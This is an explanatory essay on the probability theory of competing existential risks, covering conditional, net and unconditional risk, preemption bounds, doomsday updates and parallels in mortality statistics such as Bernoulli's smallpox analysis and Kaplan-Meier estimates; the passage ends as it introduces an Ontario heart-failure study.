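# Why the conditional probabilities of separate existential risks can add up to more than one

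## The claim, and what "the probability of a catastrophe" can mean

An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or another permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. Researchers tend to estimate the probability of each such catastrophe separately, with one figure for a nuclear war that ends humanity, another for an engineered pandemic, and another for artificial intelligence (AI) that escapes human control. These figures can add up to more than 100% without contradiction if each is conditional on nothing else having destroyed humanity earlier, because probabilities that rest on different conditions can add up to more than one.

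*Eight high-level uncertainties about global catastrophic and existential risk* (Rozendal, 2019) lists open questions about these risks on the Effective Altruism Forum. Alexey Turchin, who writes on extinction risks, replied with an example that uses made-up numbers. In it, there is a 90% chance that a biological catastrophe ends humanity before 2030. If that does not happen, there is a 90% chance that AI ends humanity between 2030 and 2050. The two figures add up to 180%, but the chance that humanity is gone by 2050 is 99%, of which 90 percentage points come from the biological catastrophe and 9 from AI.

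Suppose there are a hundred equally likely futures. In ninety of them, the biological catastrophe destroys humanity before 2030. Of the ten that reach 2030, AI destroys humanity by 2050 in nine, and people are still alive in the last one. The 90% for AI is correct, but it is a share of the ten futures that reach 2030, while the biological 90% is a share of all hundred.

A probability, in this picture, is a share of all possible futures. A conditional probability is a share of only those futures in which some condition holds, here that humanity got to 2030. Two events are mutually exclusive when no future contains both. Adding the probabilities of mutually exclusive events counts no future twice, so the sum is also a share of all futures and cannot exceed 100%. Conditional probabilities with different conditions are shares of different sets of futures, so their sum is not a share of any one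 set and can exceed 100%.

In the example, AI is preempted, meaning that another catastrophe arrives first and so removes the chance of an AI catastrophe. Turchin says that earlier risks "overshadow" later ones. If AI had come before 2030 and the biological danger after it, AI would have 90 points and biology 9, with the same total of 99. The lopsided split comes entirely from the order, so it is not evidence that one danger is worse than the other.

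### Four senses of "risk"

The word "risk" can stand for at least four different probabilities, and the example gives each of them a value.

| Sense | Definition | Biological | AI | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconditional risk | The chance that this catastrophe is the one that happens, no other having come first | 90% | 9% | 99% |
| Conditional risk | The chance of this catastrophe, given that humanity has survived every risk that comes before it | 90% | 90% | 180% |
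| Net risk | The chance this catastrophe would have in a world without the other risks | 90% | 90%, on an assumption | 180% |
| Total risk | The chance that some existential catastrophe happens within the stated period | | | 99% |

The unconditional risks add up to exactly the total risk from all the catastrophes together, but the conditional and net risks need not.

Conditional risk is the risk from AI in the futures that happen to escape the biological catastrophe. Net risk is the risk from AI if someone removed the biological danger. The 90% in the row for net risk is based on the assumption that the two are equal, but they can differ because the futures that escape may not be typical. Suppose that governments handle dangerous technology carefully in 200 of a thousand futures and carelessly in the other 800. The biological catastrophe ends 120 of the careful futures and 780 of the careless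 ones, for a total of 900, as in Turchin's example. Of the 100 futures that remain, 80 are careful. AI then ends 70 of those 80 and all 20 of the careless ones, which gives Turchin's figure of 90 in 100. If a perfect vaccine had removed the biological danger beforehand, all thousand futures would have reached 2030, and AI, at the same rates, would have ended 175 of the careful ones and all 800 of the careless ones. The conditional risk from AI is therefore 90%, while the net risk is 97.5%.

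*Concepts of existential catastrophe* (Greaves, 2023) uses the same distinction for a different purpose. Conditioning on an event discards every future in which it does not occur and keeps the relative probabilities of the rest. Counterfactual imaging instead moves the probability of each discarded future to the futures that would have come about had the event occurred. Greaves gives the example of a population discovering that AI has secretly made its dictatorship permanent. Conditioning on the discovery raises the probability that the regime is permanent, because the discovery is strong evidence of it. Imaging leaves that probability unchanged, because the discovery does not cause the regime to be permanent. Conditional risk comes from conditioning on the absence of earlier catastrophes, and net risk comes from imaging on the absence of all other catastrophes. In Turchin's example, the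 two risks are equal only if escaping the biological catastrophe provides no evidence about how the world will handle AI.

Turchin added in his comment that an existential catastrophe is by definition a one-time event, so nobody can estimate its probability from past cases, as an insurer might with house fires. *Existential Risks* (Bostrom 2002), the paper that introduced the term in its present sense, uses "probability" to mean the best current subjective estimate. Bostrom therefore counts the first test of an atomic bomb as an existential risk of its day. Some people at the time worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Physicists now know that it could not have, but those who had to decide on the test could not yet rule it out.

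If the figures are estimates of this sort, the 100% ceiling on the sum of unconditional risks applies only to one person's estimates at one time. Suppose a virologist gives a pandemic an unconditional probability of 60%, and a computer scientist gives AI the same. The virologist can give AI at most 40%, so the two disagree. Their figures add up to 120% because of that disagreement, not because of preemption.

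### How the claim took shape

Turchin had used the idea before he wrote the comment. Turchin and Denkenberger (2017), in *Global Catastrophic and Existential Risks Communication Scale*, proposed a colour code for the dangers facing humanity, modelled on the Torino scale that astronomers use to grade asteroids. Their chart of the main dangers gives the probability of each over the next hundred years, assuming that nobody acts to prevent it and that "no other catastrophes happen". The figures are therefore net risks, which can add up to more than 100%.

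Turchin and Denkenberger knew that one risk can overshadow another, and they expected their wide probability bands, most of which span a factor of a hundred, to absorb the effect. Turchin's later example shows that this does not always work. An AI risk of 90% is red on their scale (10% to 100%), but if an earlier catastrophe cuts it to 9%, it becomes orange (0.1% to 10%). They also seem to mix unconditional and net risk when they raise their estimate for engineered pandemics partly because these could come within ten to thirty years and overshadow nanotechnology and AI. Overshadowing lowers the unconditional probability of later risks but does not affect a net risk, which is assessed without regard to other risks. In their defence, they let users change a risk's colour for reasons other than probability, such as urgency.

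The same paper draws a comparison with actuaries, who calculate the probability of each cause of death given that everyone dies of something. If humanity were sure to end soon, the probability of each risk would likewise be its share of the possible endings. If humanity may survive, survival has a share too, which in Turchin's example was the one future in a hundred left over.

Rozendal's post frames the point as a matter of priorities. People often quote an existential risk as a percentage over the next century "conditional on no other catastrophic events". To compare such figures, Rozendal argues, one should discount each hazard by the probability that another catastrophe comes first. Rozendal reports hearing people outside effective altruism, the movement that the forum serves, rely on such a discount to argue that AI is not worth worrying about, because climate change will very probably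 bring catastrophe sooner. Rozendal answers that the discount is usually small. If the chance of a climate catastrophe before 2050 is 10%, the risk from AI after 2050 falls by a tenth, say from 20% to 18%. Turchin's discount is much larger only because his earlier risk is much larger. Rozendal also notes that a good outcome can have the same effect. Someone who is nearly certain that superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, will arrive before 2100 should heavily discount existential risks after 2100, because civilisation may be invulnerable by then.

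Even a discount of a tenth for climate may be too large. The 10% in the post is for a *global catastrophe*, which people would normally survive. Turchin and Denkenberger, who use that term for an event that kills at least a billion people, suggest giving any such event at least a 1% chance of leading to human extinction, and they give a collapse of civilisation a 10% chance of becoming an existential catastrophe. On those figures, a 10% chance of a climate catastrophe means roughly a 0.1% to 1% chance that climate change preempts an AI catastrophe, so the 20% for AI barely changes. A global catastrophe could delay AI by decades without causing an existential catastrophe. It could also make AI more dangerous because, as they point out, chaos and violence may damage the values of the people who later build it.

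The parts of the argument already existed when Turchin wrote his comment. He gave the total as 99% and did not add his two 90% figures, which sum to 180%.

### Why only the first catastrophe counts

All this assumes that at most one existential catastrophe can happen, and whether that is true depends on the definition. Bostrom called a risk existential if its bad outcome would annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". His 2013 definition, which according to Greaves is probably the most cited in the field, refers to *premature* extinction. Without that word, or a stated period such as "before 2050", everyone would put the total risk at 100%, because the universe will eventually run down and humanity with it.

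Extinction rules out a second catastrophe for practical purposes, but other existential catastrophes leave people alive. Bostrom sorts existential catastrophes into four kinds. In a "bang", a sudden disaster kills everyone. In a "crunch", human life goes on but can never develop into what he calls posthumanity, a far more capable successor to the present human condition. In a "shriek", some form of posthumanity arises, but it realises only a very narrow band of what was possible and desirable. In a "whimper", a posthuman civilisation slowly loses nearly everything of value. A bang can therefore follow a crunch or a shriek. Suppose a nuclear war permanently reduces the survivors to subsistence farming, and an asteroid kills them all ten thousand years later. The war curtailed humanity's potential and the asteroid annihilated what remained, so each event satisfies one half of Bostrom's definition.

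Humanity's potential can be drastically reduced more than once, because what is left after one drastic loss can suffer another. One could object that only potential matters and that it can't be destroyed twice, since the philosopher Toby Ord's definition of an existential catastrophe, which Greaves also discusses, is the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. But that objection holds only if the first loss is complete. The possibility of repeated catastrophes is clearest under the definition Greaves prefers, on which an event is an existential catastrophe if it permanently wipes out a large fraction of humanity's expected value. Expected value is the average worth of the possible futures, each weighted by its probability, with immediate and painless extinction as the zero point. Greaves suggests 90% for "a large fraction" but thinks 50% would also be reasonable. Suppose the threshold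 is 50% and humanity's future has an expected value of 100 units. A dictatorship takes over, which lowers the value to 40, and then permanently ruins the climate, which lowers it to 10. Each event destroyed more than half of the value that remained before it, so both were existential catastrophes.

On Greaves's account, humanity can even recover from an existential catastrophe. She describes a world dictatorship that has about a 1% chance of falling before humans die out, and she counts its arrival as an existential catastrophe. If the regime fell, she would call that an existential *eucatastrophe*, an event as good as an existential catastrophe is bad. Humanity would then have a whole future to lose again. A reader who takes Bostrom's "permanently" strictly would instead say that no existential catastrophe had taken place, because the loss wasn't permanent.

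The solution is to count only the first existential catastrophe, which makes the unconditional risks mutually exclusive whichever definition one prefers. Without this convention, even unconditional risks can add up to more than one. Suppose there is a 70% chance that a permanent dictatorship takes over in this century and a 60% chance, whether or not it does, that a pandemic ends humanity in the next. These unconditional probabilities add up to 130% because the 42% of futures that contain both events are counted twice. Under the convention, the pandemic counts only in the 30% of futures without a dictatorship, so its risk is 18% and the total risk is 88%.

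Counting this way ignores how severe each catastrophe is. A dictatorship that a pandemic cuts short after fifty years and one that torments billions of people for a million years each count as one catastrophe. That does no harm when adding up probabilities, but it would matter a great deal to anyone asking how bad each outcome is.

The convention also needs a rule for catastrophes with more than one cause. Turchin and Denkenberger raise the possibility of a double catastrophe, in which two disasters together wipe out humanity although neither would have done so alone. A virus designed with the help of AI poses a similar problem, since it could be listed as a biological or an AI catastrophe. Listing it under both headings would count it twice. Such an event can go under either heading, or under a separate one for combinations, as long as it is listed only once.

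## The mathematics of risks that preempt one another

If each catastrophe has one heading and only the first one counts, it takes a few lines to prove that unconditional risks add up to the total risk. Take a list of $n$ dangers that covers everything, if necessary with a last entry for "anything else". For each danger, collect the futures in which it causes the first existential catastrophe within the stated period. No future belongs to two of these collections, because only one catastrophe can be the first. Every future that contains an existential catastrophe belongs to one of them, because some catastrophe has to be the first. The sizes of the collections therefore add up to the share of futures in which any catastrophe happens:

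$$u_1 + u_2 + \dots + u_n = T$$

Here $u_i$ is the unconditional risk from danger $i$, and $T$ is the total risk. Since $T$ is a probability, the sum cannot exceed one. The proof does not depend on what causes the catastrophes, when they occur, or whether they influence each other. If a list leaves out some dangers, its sum is at most $T$, so it cannot exceed one either.

The EA Forum reference entry *Total existential risk* defines the total as the cumulative risk of an existential catastrophe and compares particular risks by how much each contributes to it. Unconditional risks suit that purpose because they add up to exactly the total. The comparison assumes that catastrophes differ in probability but hardly in severity. The entry justifies this by arguing that histories with an existential catastrophe differ little in value from one another, compared with how far they all fall short of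 a history in which humanity fulfils its potential. It allows for two exceptions. One is a catastrophe that also creates astronomical suffering. The other is a technology such as AI, which could destroy humanity's potential but could also help to realise it, a benefit that a tally of risks omits.

### Risks in sequence

Suppose the dangers come in a fixed order and each is over before the next begins. Let $c_i$ be the conditional risk from the $i$-th danger, and let $S_i$ be the share of all futures that survive the first $i$ dangers, with $S_0 = 1$. Of the futures that reach danger $i$, a share $c_i$ end there and the rest go on. So

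$$u_i = c_i\,S_{i-1} \qquad \text{and} \qquad S_i = (1-c_i)\,S_{i-1}.$$

Applying the second equation repeatedly, from the first danger onwards, turns these into formulas that contain only the conditional risks:

$$u_i = c_i\,(1-c_1)(1-c_2)\cdots(1-c_{i-1})$$

$$T = 1-(1-c_1)(1-c_2)\cdots(1-c_n)$$

Suppose three dangers each have a conditional risk of 50%. The first ends half of all futures. The second ends half of the remainder, or 25% of the original number, and the third ends half of what is left, or 12.5%. One future in eight survives, so the total risk is 87.5%, although the conditional risks add up to 150%.

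These formulas multiply survival chances, but they do not require the risks to be independent. Each $c_i$ is a share of the survivors, so it reflects what survival implies about the world. In the earlier example with careful and careless governments, the conditional risk of 90% for AI already allows for the mix of worlds that reach 2030, and the formula correctly gives $1 - 0.1 \times 0.1 = 99\%$. Independence matters only if someone uses net risks in the formula instead. The net risks in that example, 90% and 97.5%, would give 99.75%, which is too high because the careless worlds were prone to both catastrophes but could suffer only one.

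The gap between a conditional risk and the corresponding unconditional risk is $c_i(1-S_{i-1})$, the conditional risk times the share of futures that earlier catastrophes have already ended. The sum of the conditional risks exceeds the total risk by the sum of these gaps. With three risks of 50%, the gaps are 0, 25 and 37.5 percentage points, which add up to the difference between the 150% sum and the 87.5% total risk. With two risks, the excess is $c_1c_2$. In Turchin's example, that is 81 percentage points, the difference between 180% and 99%.

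With three dangers, as with Turchin's two, the order affects only how the total divides. Conditional risks of 50%, 20% and 10% give unconditional risks of 50%, 10% and 4% in that order, and 10%, 18% and 36% in the reverse order. Both sets add up to 64%. (In the real world, a change of order would often change the conditional risks as well, since a later danger meets a different world.)

It is also possible to work backwards. Dividing an unconditional risk by the share of futures that reach it gives the conditional risk:

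$$c_i = \frac{u_i}{1-u_1-\dots-u_{i-1}}$$

Unconditional risks of 40%, 30% and 20% therefore correspond to conditional risks of 40%, 50% and 66.7%. The unconditional figures fall from each danger to the next while the conditional ones rise, so two people could look at the same forecast and disagree about which danger is the biggest. The conditional figures add up to 156.7%, even though there is a 10% chance that no catastrophe happens.

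The conditional probabilities can add up to more than one only if their conditions differ. In the example of three risks of 50%, the second danger ends 50% of the futures that survive the first, and the third ends 25% of them, for a total of 75%. The proof at the start of this section still holds if "all futures" is replaced with "all futures that survive the first danger". Preemption therefore does not justify a forecast that, if humanity reaches 2050, there is a 60% chance that AI will end it and a 60% chance that a pandemic will. Those figures share a condition, so the forecaster has made a mistake. Estimates that each assume the arrival of a different technology have different conditions, so they can add up to more than one.

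### The 63% limit

The sum of the conditional risks can grow without bound as the list gets longer. But a large sum forces the total risk to be large as well, and the proof of this needs only one inequality. For every number $x$, $1-x \le e^{-x}$, because the straight line $1-x$ touches the curve $e^{-x}$ at $x=0$ and lies below it everywhere else. Applying this to each survival chance and multiplying gives

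$$(1-c_1)(1-c_2)\cdots(1-c_n) \le e^{-(c_1+c_2+\dots+c_n)}.$$

The left side is the chance that humanity survives all the risks. The total risk is therefore at least $1-e^{-C}$, where $C$ is the sum of the conditional risks. When $C$ is greater than one, the total risk exceeds $1-1/e$, or about 63.2%.

The limit is higher when there are few dangers on the list. For a given sum, the chance of surviving all the dangers is greatest when they are equally large, so $n$ conditional risks that add up to more than one imply a total risk above $1-(1-1/n)^n$. This limit is 75% for two dangers, 70.4% for three and 65.1% for ten. A hundred dangers of 1% each, which sum to 100%, give a total of 63.4%. Unequal risks with the same sum give a higher total. For example, conditional risks of 90% and 10% give 91%, compared with 75% for two risks of 50%.

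The limit can be used to check whether preemption could explain a set of figures. Suppose someone gives conditional risks that add up to 120% but also thinks humanity will probably survive the century. These beliefs conflict, because the figures imply a total risk of at least 70%. If someone puts the total risk at 20%, the same inequality limits the sum of their conditional risks to at most $-\ln(0.8)$, or 22.3%, so preemption can account for no more than 2.3 points of excess. The excess is tiny when the risks are small. For example, conditional risks of 1%, 2% and 3% add up to 6% and give a total risk of 5.9%.

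### Risks that run side by side

Most dangers overlap in time. A nuclear war and an engineered pandemic could each happen in any year of the century, so they have no fixed order. The sequence formulas still apply if one divides the century into very short slices. The conditional risk in each slice is the length of the slice times the hazard rate, which is the chance per unit of time that the catastrophe happens given that none has happened yet. For a single danger with a constant hazard rate $h$, multiplying the survival chances of all the slices gives a chance of $e^{-ht}$ of surviving $t$ years.

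Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the hazard rate is 2% a year for a pandemic that ends humanity and 1% a year for a nuclear war that does so, and that the two are independent. Over 100 years, different meanings of "the risk" give very different figures.

| Quantity | Pandemic | Nuclear war | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Net risk | 86.5% | 63.2% | 149.7% |
| Unconditional risk | 63.3% | 31.7% | 95.0% |
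| Risk given that the other catastrophe never happened | 92.7% | 86.4% | 179.1% |

The net risks are $1-e^{-2}$ and $1-e^{-1}$, because in a world with only one of the dangers its own hazard rate is the only one that counts. When both are present the rates add up to 3% a year, and the total risk is $1-e^{-3}$, or 95.0%. To split this total, note that at every moment a pandemic is twice as likely to strike as a war, so pandemics account for two thirds of the catastrophes. In general, with hazard rates $h_1$ and $h_2$ over $t$ years, the first danger's unconditional risk is

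$$u_1=\int_0^t h_1e^{-(h_1+h_2)s}\,ds=\frac{h_1}{h_1+h_2}\left(1-e^{-(h_1+h_2)t}\right).$$

The expression inside the integral is the chance that humanity lasts until time $s$ and that a pandemic strikes just then. (The net risk from war equals the 63% limit because a rate of 1% over 100 years adds up to exactly one. The 63.3% for pandemics is close to it by accident.)

A longer period widens the gap between the net and the unconditional risks. Over thousands of years, both net risks approach 100%, so their sum approaches 200%. By then one of the two catastrophes has almost certainly happened, and the unconditional risks approach the probabilities that each happens first, 66.7% and 33.3%.

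The last row of the table differs from the net risks, even though the dangers are independent, because conditioning on there having been no war is not the same as making war impossible. Out of 10,000 futures, a pandemic comes first in 6,335, a war comes first in 3,167, and neither happens in 498. Conditioning on no war discards the 3,167, and a pandemic strikes in 6,335 of the 6,833 that remain, or 92.7%. If nuclear war were impossible, all 10,000 futures would remain, and a pandemic would strike later in the century in 2,312 of the 3,167 where a war would have come first. Adding these to the 6,335 gives 8,647, which is the net risk of 86.5%.

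Without the war, only 73% of those 3,167 futures would have had a pandemic, because part of the century had already passed without one. Discarding them therefore leaves a group with more pandemics than average. In many of the remaining futures, there was no war because a pandemic had already ended humanity. The effect is larger for nuclear war, whose probability rises from 63.2% to 86.4%, because war came first in so many of the futures without a pandemic.

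This is the distinction that Greaves draws between conditioning and imaging, and here the two give different answers even though the dangers are independent. In Turchin's example, independence was enough to make them agree because the biological danger ended before the danger from AI began. An instruction to estimate a risk "given no other catastrophe" is therefore ambiguous for dangers that overlap. Two forecasters who agree completely about the world might answer 86.5% and 92.7%.

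### When the risks depend on one another

If the dangers are not independent, the net risks no longer determine the total, but they still confine it to a range. For each danger, consider the futures in which it would strike within the period if all the others were absent. A catastrophe happens in a future if at least one danger would strike there. The total risk is therefore the share of futures that these groups cover between them. They must cover at least as much as the largest group does alone. They cover most when they do not overlap, and even then no more than the sum of their sizes or the whole of the possible futures, whichever is smaller. If $r_i$ is the net risk from danger $i$, then

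$$\max(r_1,\dots,r_n)\;\le\; T\;\le\;\min(1,\;r_1+\dots+r_n).$$

With two dangers, the sum of the conditional probabilities exceeds the total probability of catastrophe by the probability of the futures in which both would have struck. These are also the futures in which one danger preempts the other.

Toby Ord uses three cases to explore this range in *The Precipice*. *Open questions in chapter 6 of The Precipice*, a set of critical notes on the book, describes the check he recommends, which is to assume that the risks are independent, then fully correlated, then fully anticorrelated, and see how much the result changes. With net risks of 10% and 20%, the first danger would strike in ten of a hundred futures and the second in twenty. If the risks are fully anticorrelated, these futures are all different, so the total is 30%. If they are independent, the first danger would strike in a tenth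 of the second's twenty futures, an overlap of two, so the total is 28%. If they are fully correlated, all ten futures are among the twenty, so the total is 20%.

If the dangers are independent, the total risk is much closer to the top of the range than to the bottom, especially when the individual risks are small. Ten dangers with net risks of 1% each give a total risk of 10% if they are anticorrelated, 9.6% if they are independent and 1% if they are fully correlated. Preemption therefore makes the sum of small risks only slightly too high if the dangers are independent, but the sum could be ten times too high if they have a common cause.

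Ord expects "some positive correlation between most pairs of risks", which would put the total risk below the figure for independent risks. Great-power war could be one common cause. *Open questions in chapter 6 of The Precipice* quotes his estimate that about a tenth of the existential risk over the next hundred years would disappear if the great powers were certain not to fight each other. It leaves open whether the expectation of positive correlation is justified and whether anyone can estimate such correlations reliably. Observation alone may never settle these questions, because a world that suffers one existential catastrophe does not show what would have followed.

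The 63% limit for net risks also fails when the dangers are dependent. If two dangers would each end humanity in the same 60% of futures, perhaps the ones in which governments lose control of dangerous research, their net risks add up to 120%, but the total risk is 60%. With more dangers of this kind, the sum could grow without limit while the total stayed at 60%. We can only be sure that the total is at least as large as the largest net risk, which is at least as large as the average one. Two net risks that add up to more than 100% therefore imply a total above 50%, while ten that do so imply only a total above 10%.

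Conditional risks in sequence still obey the limit in this example. If the first danger always comes before the second, the first has a conditional risk of 60%. The second threatens none of the futures that survive the first, so its conditional risk is zero and the sum is 60%. One has to know which of the two kinds of figures a published set contains before applying the limit to it.

Negative correlation between risks is limited, because two net risks of 60% add up to 120% and so must overlap in at least 20% of possible futures. Smaller risks can be mutually exclusive, and *When two existential risks are better than one* (Miller, 2018) treats the great filter and unfriendly AI this way. The great filter is a hypothetical obstacle that stops nearly all civilisations before they spread visibly through space. An AI that destroyed its makers might well spread through space itself, in which case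 it could not explain why we see no signs of other civilisations. In Miller's models, people have evidence for both dangers but know that at most one is real. Miller suggests that humanity should possibly be more optimistic in that position than if it had evidence for only one.

A toy case shows how this could be true, even though it sounds paradoxical. Suppose there is a 30% chance that the filter lies ahead, a 30% chance that AI will be unfriendly, and a 40% chance of neither. There is an 80% chance that researchers use sound methods, which detect a danger exactly when it is real. Otherwise, each of their verdicts is a coin toss. If they report only the filter, the chance that one of the dangers is real rises from 60% to 93%. If they report both, their methods cannot be sound, because sound methods would never detect two dangers that exclude each other. The reports must then be coin tosses,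 so the chance goes back to 60%.

The total risk is guaranteed to lie between the largest net risk and the sum of the net risks only if dangers interact solely through preemption. The double catastrophes of Turchin and Denkenberger violate this assumption. If a war and a famine would together end humanity in 5% of futures, but neither would alone, then both net risks are zero and the total is 5%, which exceeds their sum. The total can also be lower than the largest net risk if one danger protects against another. Suppose pandemics would end humanity in 30% of futures without AI, but AI arrives first, prevents every pandemic, and ends humanity in 10% of futures. The total risk is then 10%, far below the 30% net risk from pandemics.

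### Many threats at once

*Universal Doomsday* (Gerig, Olum and Vilenkin, 2013) applies the product formula to civilisations in general. Each civilisation faces $N$ independent threats early in its history, and a fraction $f_i$ of civilisations survive the $i$-th, so the fraction that survive them all is $f_1f_2\cdots f_N$. Nobody knows these fractions, so the paper assumes that each is equally likely to take any value between zero and one, independently of the others. Each fraction then averages one half, so the chance of surviving all the threats is $2^{-N}$. For three threats that is 12.5%, the same as in the example with three risks of 50%.

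The model assumes that the threats are independent and that the unknown fractions are too, and the result depends heavily on the second assumption. If a single unknown fraction $f$ applied to every threat, because some general quality such as caution decided them all, the chance of surviving $N$ threats would be the average of $f^N$, which is $1/(N+1)$. Each threat on its own would still have a net risk of 50%, but three of them would give a total risk of 75% instead of 87.5%. In sequence, the conditional risks would be 50%, 33.3% and 25%, because surviving each threat is evidence that the civilisation is hardier. Uncertainty about a common cause is thus enough to make risks positively correlated, even if they would be independent once the common cause was known.

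Gerig and colleagues then ask what people should infer from living early in their civilisation's history. Suppose that a civilisation which survives the threats eventually contains $R$ times as many people as one that does not. If surviving civilisations were common, nearly everyone would live in one and would be born after the threats had passed. Someone who finds that humanity has not yet passed them should therefore think it more likely that few civilisations do. When $\ln R$ is much larger than $N$, the chance of survival after this update is roughly

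$$\frac{N!}{(\ln R)^N}.$$

For $R$ equal to a billion, this is about 5% with one threat (down from 50% before the update), 0.5% with two (from 25%) and one in 1,500 with three (from 12.5%). The older doomsday argument, which considers only one civilisation, would cut a 50% chance to about one in a billion. All these reductions depend on the disputed premise that people should reason as if they were picked at random from everyone who actually exists. If the pick is from everyone who *might* exist, the update disappears. Gerig and colleagues disagree among themselves about which is right.

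They also consider an unknown number of threats, since nobody before the 1930s could have listed nuclear war. In this version, half of all civilisations survive each threat. If the average number of threats is about three and the probability of larger numbers falls very quickly, the updated chance of survival is about 2%. If the average is almost the same but the probability falls more slowly, and $R$ is a billion, the chance is about four in a million. The difference comes from the possibility of a very long list of threats. Such a list is unlikely beforehand, but it would make surviving civilisations so rare that the update makes it much more probable.

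*Implications of a search for intergalactic civilizations on prior estimates* (2021) also divides a probability into $n$ factors, in this case the chance that a civilisation at humanity's stage will expand across the cosmos. Its update starts from the rival premise about who might exist, and makes every independent cause of failure more likely in the same way, provided that all such civilisations face it. In one version, the first factor is the chance of surviving until the necessary technology exists, and the second is the chance of expanding given survival. These two can be multiplied whether or not they are independent, because the second is conditional on the first. Updating them equally does require independence, meaning that learning one factor would reveal nothing about the other.

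## The same effect in mortality statistics

There are no past existential catastrophes to check these formulas against, but death records show the same effect in many millions of cases, because a person can die only once. Statisticians call causes of death that preempt one another *competing risks*. The review *Mathematical epidemiology* traces the subject to John Graunt, who in 1662 used the weekly death records of London parishes to compare the risks of dying from various diseases.

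Statisticians call the unconditional risk of dying from a cause its *crude* probability, and the risk with every other cause removed its *net* probability. They can calculate crude probabilities directly from good death records, but they have to infer net probabilities because no population has ever faced only one cause of death.

### Life without smallpox

In eighteenth-century Europe, smallpox caused about one death in thirteen. Doctors could prevent it by inoculation, which gave someone a mild case and lifelong immunity. But the procedure sometimes killed. The Swiss mathematician Daniel Bernoulli wanted to encourage inoculation, so he worked out how long people would live if smallpox disappeared. His 1760 memoir is available in English as *An attempt at a new analysis of the mortality caused by smallpox* (Bernoulli and Blower, 2004).

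Bernoulli began with Edmond Halley's table of the number of people alive at each age in Breslau, which did not separate deaths by cause. He therefore assumed that, each year, one in eight of those who had never had smallpox caught it, and that one in eight of those who caught it died. On these assumptions, 300 of 1,300 newborns die in their first year, 17.1 of them from smallpox and about 283 from other diseases.

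He then recalculated survival without smallpox, one year at a time. In this calculation, 1,017.1 children reach their first birthday instead of 1,000. In the second year, other diseases kill 133 of the original 1,000. The same proportion of 1,017.1 is 135.3, so 881.8 children reach their second birthday instead of 855. Bernoulli continued in this way to age 25 and used a shortcut for later ages. Life expectancy at birth rose from 26 years and 7 months to 29 years and 9 months.

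By the age of 24, smallpox has killed 98.3 of the 1,300, but removing it leaves only 79.7 more people alive at that age. The other 18.6 escape smallpox and die of something else. Bernoulli's figures also give crude and net probabilities of death by age 24:

| | Smallpox | Other diseases | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crude probability | 7.6% | 48.4% | 56.0% |
| Net probability | 11.9% | 49.9% | 61.8% |

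The crude figures add up to the share of the 1,300 who actually die by that age. The net figure for other diseases comes from the smallpox-free table. The net figure for smallpox is the share who would die of it if nothing else could kill a child. About 95% would catch smallpox by the age of 24, and one in eight of those would die. The crude figure for smallpox is much lower because so many infants die of other diseases before they can catch smallpox.

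The mathematician Jean d'Alembert objected that the chances of catching smallpox and of dying from it must vary with age. *How history of mathematics can help to face a crisis situation* (Gosztonyi, 2021) recounts that he thought it unreasonable to build a model without data on that variation. He also found a method that needs no model of infection. It divides the deaths from a disease at each age by the number of people alive at that age, which gives the death rate to subtract from total mortality. *Daniel Bernoulli's epidemiological model revisited* (Dietz and Heesterbeek, 2002) points out that d'Alembert's method works for any cause of death, while Bernoulli's works only for infections that leave survivors immune.

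Both methods assume that people saved from smallpox would die of other diseases at the same rate as everyone else. Bernoulli thought this "undoubtedly" true. But if smallpox mostly killed sickly children who would soon have died of something else, removing it would save fewer lives than he calculated. Dietz and Heesterbeek call this independence the key assumption of his model and cite evidence that it needs modification.

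### Two ways to count the same deaths

Modern clinical studies run into the same problem when patients drop out. If a patient moves abroad after a year, the researchers know only that she was alive until then. Statisticians say that her record is *censored* at one year. The Kaplan-Meier method is the standard way to use such incomplete records. Each time someone has the event under study, the researcher divides the number of events by the number of patients still under observation. One minus this fraction is the chance of getting past that moment without the event, and the product of these chances is the chance of getting through the whole period. *Inverse probability of treatment-weighted competing risks analysis* gives the formula as

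$$S(t)=\prod_{t_j\le t}\left(1-\frac{d_j}{n_j}\right),$$

where $d_j$ is the number of events at time $t_j$ and $n_j$ is the number of patients still at risk.

Suppose a study follows 100 patients for two years. In the first year, 50 die of heart disease. In the second year, 30 of the remaining 50 die of cancer, and 20 patients are alive at the end. A researcher interested in one cause might treat deaths from the other as if those patients had moved abroad. For heart disease, the Kaplan-Meier method then gives

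$$1-\left(1-\tfrac{50}{100}\right)\left(1-\tfrac{0}{50}\right)=50\%.$$

For cancer, there are no events among the 100 patients in the first year. The 50 who die of heart disease then drop out of the calculation, and there are 30 events among the 50 who remain:

$$1-\left(1-\tfrac{0}{100}\right)\left(1-\tfrac{30}{50}\right)=60\%.$$

The two figures add up to 110%, although only 80 of the 100 patients died.

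The alternative is the *cumulative incidence function*, which gives the crude probability. For each year, it multiplies the share of the original patients still alive at the start by the share of these survivors who die of the cause during the year, and then it adds the results for all years. For heart disease, this gives $1\times\frac{50}{100}+\frac12\times\frac{0}{50}=50\%$. For cancer, it gives $1\times\frac{0}{100}+\frac12\times\frac{30}{50}=30\%$. The sum is 80%, the true total.

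The extra 30 points for cancer come from patients who had already died of heart disease. The Kaplan-Meier calculation drops these 50 patients and uses the 50 survivors to represent them. Since 60% of the survivors died of cancer the following year, the calculation in effect adds 30 cancer deaths among the dropped patients. This is reasonable for patients who moved abroad, because they can still die of cancer there. Even then, the reason for dropping out must be unrelated to when the event would occur, as Satagopan, Ben-Porat and colleagues (2004) explain in *A note on competing risks in survival data analysis*.

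The 60% is still correct as the conditional risk of cancer for a patient who survives the first year. If the causes are independent, it is also the net risk, which *Modelling competing risks in nephrology research* describes as the probability in an "ideal world" where the other events do not exist. Bernoulli wanted to know about such a world, and his smallpox-free table is in effect a Kaplan-Meier calculation with smallpox deaths censored: $1300\times(1-\frac{282.9}{1300})\times(1-\frac{133}{1000}) = 881.8$. But it is a mistake to give a patient the 60% as her chance of dying from the disease in the real world.

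### Heart-failure patients in Ontario

Austin, Lee and Fine (2016), in *Introduction to the Analysis of Survival Data*, measured the size of this mistake in 16,237 patients admitted to 103 Ontario hospitals with heart failure between 1999 and 2005. They used death records to follow each patient for five years. In that time 10,215 died, 5,970 from cardiovascular causes and 4,245 from other causes.

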